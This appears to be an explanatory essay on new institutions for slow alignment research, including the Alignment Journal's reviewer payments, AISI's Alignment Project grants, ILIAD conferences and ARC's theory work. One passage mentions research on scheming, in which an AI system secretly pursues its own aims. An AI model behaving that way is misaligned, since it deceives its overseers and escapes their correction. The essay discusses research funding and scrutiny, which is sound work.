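Someone who plans to spend ten years on one alignment question needs an income for those years, colleagues who can judge unfinished work, and a way to show that they are putting in effort even when they have no results. Alignment researchers and their funders have recently started a journal, a grant programme and a series of conferences, each of which meets some of these needs.

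### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal began inviting papers in September 2026. Its founders think existing venues serve conceptual alignment research badly. In their view, traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the subject, while machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in AI's abilities over long-term understanding. Online forums are quick, but experts closely review only the most popular posts, and universities don't reward them for this work.

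A paper's main claim must be one that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It could be a theorem, a proof that some approach cannot work, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors welcome experiments that test such a claim. They reject papers that only introduce a benchmark, and interpretability papers that report findings from a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Much of the alignment research published in 2025 would probably fall outside this scope.

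The Alignment Journal also asks for negative results, including failed attempts to turn an idea into mathematics, as long as the author can explain the failure. This could help the theorist from the opening example, whose three years of failed proofs might yield a paper showing that a whole type of proof cannot succeed. Someone who had only run out of ideas would have nothing to submit. The journal also says each paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. This rule may count against slow research, because foundational work may not be useful to anyone for years.

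Peer reviewers usually work for nothing, but this journal pays them. In April 2026 the founders suggested a fee of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline. For a 20-page paper, an excellent review would earn $500 more than an ordinary one, while finishing a week early would add only $100. The fee therefore rewards careful reading more than speed. In Liu and colleagues' model, careful reviews give exploratory papers a better chance. The founders expected to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimated it costs to produce a typical American paper. They also worried that editors might overpay their friends. Some reviewers cannot accept the money, including many government employees and foreign students on education visas.

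Reviewers stay anonymous while they assess a paper, but if the editors accept it, the journal publishes the reviewers' names by default. One reviewer also writes a public summary of the paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. The founders tried this at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. One paper there was about when an agent that follows a particular theory of decision-making would choose to keep following it. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers looking for new mathematics might find the proofs disappointing. Herrmann said the paper's real contribution was to make a vague idea precise. A hiring committee could learn much more from this summary than from the paper's acceptance.

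The conference also paid its reviewers, at a cost of about $850 a paper. They sent their first reports promptly but replied to authors more slowly afterwards, and the summaries caused very little conflict. This is weak evidence for paying reviewers, because the conference's deadlines could also explain the prompt reports. When the founders described the trial in April, they had not yet issued the payments or asked reviewers for their views on being paid.

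Two managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, run *The Alignment Journal*, and eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions with advice from a board of seven. Charitable donors are paying for its first year. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that anyone could submit a paper. At that point, its website listed no published papers and four under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three. It is much too early to know whether the journal has changed what anyone studies.

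### Credit outside the field

The new journal plans to give its papers permanent identifiers and a citable final version, which is easy to do. It has less control over whether tenure committees value those papers, because it has no impact factor yet and few people outside the field have heard of it. Authors can't publish the same work elsewhere, but they may submit a much longer version of a conference paper. A junior researcher could therefore get credit for the conference paper first and the journal paper later. This only works for research that a conference would accept, though, and the founders mainly want to help papers that conferences turn down.

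The journal's best asset is probably the reputation of the people who run it. The editors and advisers include professors at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. They could explain the journal's standards to their departments and employers. The founders also plan awards for the best papers, which might impress a committee more than the journal's name. Tenured academics risk the least by publishing there first, and their papers may give the journal the standing that junior authors need.

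Seeking outside respect may limit what the journal can accept. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, an organiser replied that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new technical journal. The scope includes moral philosophy and decision theory, but a researcher still trying to define the problem may not have an argument precise enough to be wrong, and such work depends most on colleagues' opinions. The journal therefore seems better suited to slow mathematics than to slow conceptual research.

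### The Alignment Project

A grant can pay a researcher's salary while the research is under way, which a journal can't do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners later brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants entered the first round. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7 per cent of all applicants.

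AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives a typical funding range of £50,000 to £1 million per project. AISI expected most projects to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default. Its announcement of the 60 winners lists mathematics and learning theory among their fields, but doesn't give the length of each grant or the share of funding that went to theory.

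These grants are short for a slow goal. The slow project in the earlier invented example has a 26 per cent chance of producing a result within two years, so someone whose salary depended on the grant would usually have to apply for the next one without a result.

The grants may do more for people who already have secure jobs. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who hold named chairs in economics at Yale and MIT, are using the economics of incentives and information to study how people might control AI systems. They probably don't need the money to keep their posts, so it can cover the cost of moving into a new subject, which Myers found to be high. Several of AISI's choices could bring established academics into alignment research in this way, which might make the subject more respectable in their departments.

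AISI judged the first applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the applicants' ability. Staff then helped shortlisted applicants better explain how their work would make a difference. Richard Ngo's objection to asking for such explanations applies here too, but a slow project could still score well on the other criteria.

Researchers who won one-year grants could not count on another round. AISI had said the next round would open in the summer of 2026, but by August it was reporting in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. Because the programme might not return, it could not provide the advance commitment that Manso's theory calls for.

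The rules for progress reports also matter. In a separate programme that opened in March 2025, AISI paid researchers monthly in arrears, after they reported on agreed milestones. This arrangement, like the milestone payments at the NSF's X-Labs, would suit a team building software better than a theorist.

### Separate communities

The organisation ILIAD supports mathematical research on alignment, runs a series of conferences, including ODYSSEY, and helps to run the Alignment Journal. ILIAD's organisers wanted to connect academics with the people who discuss alignment online. The first issue of the conference proceedings contained nine workshop papers. John Wentworth would go further and bring people trained to the level of a physics postdoc into a largely separate community.

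Such a community could change who decides a researcher's standing. In the earlier example, only three of the 50 newcomers to a hard problem remained after three years. If patient colleagues had cut the share leaving each year from 60 to 30 per cent, 17 would have remained. The larger group could train students and share what it learned from failures. But it might also include more people who were making no progress, and members who admired one another's persistence might be slow to notice this.

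No one appears to have published figures on whether people who attend ILIAD's conferences keep working on hard questions longer than similar people who don't. The conferences also last only a few days, so participants still need a job or a grant for the rest of the year.

### Insularity and outside scrutiny

Critics think AI safety is already too separate from the rest of science. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members often train, find funding and publish within their own circle. Many live close together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few donors fund much of their work. The largest may be Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder and has spent more than $205 million on the risks of advanced AI since January 2024.

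In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities usually gave for avoiding mainstream venues, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent methods published years ago. Other critics worry about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They fear that a few close-knit authors who already expect dangerous AI will read too much into a model's behaviour, as researchers did with apes' supposed use of language some 50 years ago.

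Working with people one knows also has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, found it much easier to assess people he already knew. On a slow project, a colleague who has followed the work for years may be the only person who can tell that it is going well.

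Transformer relies mainly on interviews, so it cannot show that insiders' research is worse than that of academics who use peer review. One of its examples suggests that insiders can correct themselves. It describes the popularity of interpretability as possible groupthink, but also mentions that Google DeepMind pulled back from some of this work after Neel Nanda's team tested autoencoders.

The criticism is more serious for slow theory, because theorists can seldom run tests like these. If everyone in a small community shares a picture of the problem, their agreement is little evidence that the picture is right. A separate community could keep its own jobs and training but reduce this risk by asking outsiders to examine its results. The Alignment Journal intends to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, who could check a proof or point out that somebody had already published the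 idea, but would be less able to judge whether the result matters for alignment.

The new institutions also overlap. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for most of the journal's first year and also helps fund the Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving, one of the journal's advisers, used to be AISI's chief scientist. This is not improper, and a small field needs its experts to do several jobs. But a researcher whose ideas these people disliked might struggle to get either a grant or a publication.

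### Independent researchers

Independent researchers, who have no university or company post, face no tenure review, but they may face the end of a grant every year without a salary to fall back on or colleagues to vouch for them. The Alignment Project accepted applications from them, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists salaries among the costs the grants can cover. Coefficient Giving also supports individuals, but the total that Transformer reports includes universities and non-profits as well.

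Other offers have conditions that favor some kinds of research over others. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports new technologies, runs hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power, with priority for projects that use AI heavily and for people who will take part in person. An isolated theorist might benefit from the company, but would have to live near one of the hubs and might not need the computing power.

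*Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes awards of up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, to support safety research on models that anyone can download. The grants include no salary, so they are useful to researchers who already have an income and want to run experiments, but they don't cover a theorist's living expenses. If free computing is easier to get than a salary, some independent researchers will choose experiments over theory for that reason alone.

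### Rewards for explaining neglected problems

Wei Dai thinks researchers should do more to help company leaders and policymakers understand neglected problems. A funder could encourage this with a prize or a salary for people who do it well. Someone can explain a problem in a few months, so they don't need the ten years of security that a long grant provides. But at present they may get less credit than someone who publishes a minor technical result, and a prize or salary would relieve that pressure.

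The Alignment Journal might provide some of that credit, because it accepts papers that explain or bring together existing ideas if they offer enough insight. But it rejects position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and its readers are researchers. An explanation that persuades a company to delay a release could be very different from one the journal would accept.

Paying for persuasion is also risky because a vivid account of an imaginary danger might win more attention than a careful account of a real one. A funder could ask readers to describe the problem in their own words, say what would count as progress on it, and consider the best objection. It could also pay people who show that a supposedly neglected problem doesn't matter. This would make the reward less attractive to people who only want to raise alarm.

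Explaining a slow research problem to funders is not enough to get the work done. If a funder understands a ten-year problem but offers only one-year grants, researchers will probably divide it into pieces they can finish within a year.

### Judging unfinished work

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group founded by Paul Christiano, may offer a better way to track slow research. ARC wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic by studying what the system learned in training, without waiting for the behaviour to appear in a test. If a model behaved catastrophically once in a million uses, ten thousand random tests would miss this about 99 per cent of the time.

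Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, writes that a new principle has given ARC many concrete technical problems over about 15 months. Solving some of them clarified the larger goal, which helped the group make further technical progress. Problems like these let colleagues see whether someone is working and whether an approach has failed. However, this is an insider's account, and progress on the smaller problems doesn't guarantee that the whole plan will work.

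The table compares ARC's approach with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Secure time for the researcher | Who judges progress | Can the judge tell failure from idleness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Journal | None | Editors and reviewers, once there is a paper | Sometimes, if the author can explain why an idea failed |
| Alignment Project | Usually six months to two years | AISI and its reviewers, at least at the start | Possibly, if specialists read about failed attempts |
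| ILIAD conferences | None | Other participants | Only if they follow the work between meetings |
| Thinking Machines credits | None | The company, when it awards the credits | Use of the credits shows activity but not good ideas |
| Prize for explaining a problem (proposed) | None before the award | The intended readers | No, because an unpersuasive explanation may have taken a lot of work |
| Job at a theory group such as ARC | As long as the post lasts | Colleagues who know the subject | Often, if the goal divides into smaller problems |

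A job in a specialist group looks best on all three questions, but ARC and groups like it employ very few people. Members of one group may also share the same mistakes, so a journal that sends their results to outsiders would help them. A journal or conference could help such a group a lot but would do little for a researcher who has no income.

None of these institutions appears to have published data on whether it leads people to choose slower questions or stay with them for longer. AISI, which funded 60 of the 101 proposals on its shortlist, could follow the funded and unfunded applicants for several years and record who was still working on the question they had proposed. The funded applicants may have been more committed from the start, and the groups are so small that, by the usual statistical standards, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 30 percentage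 points or more.
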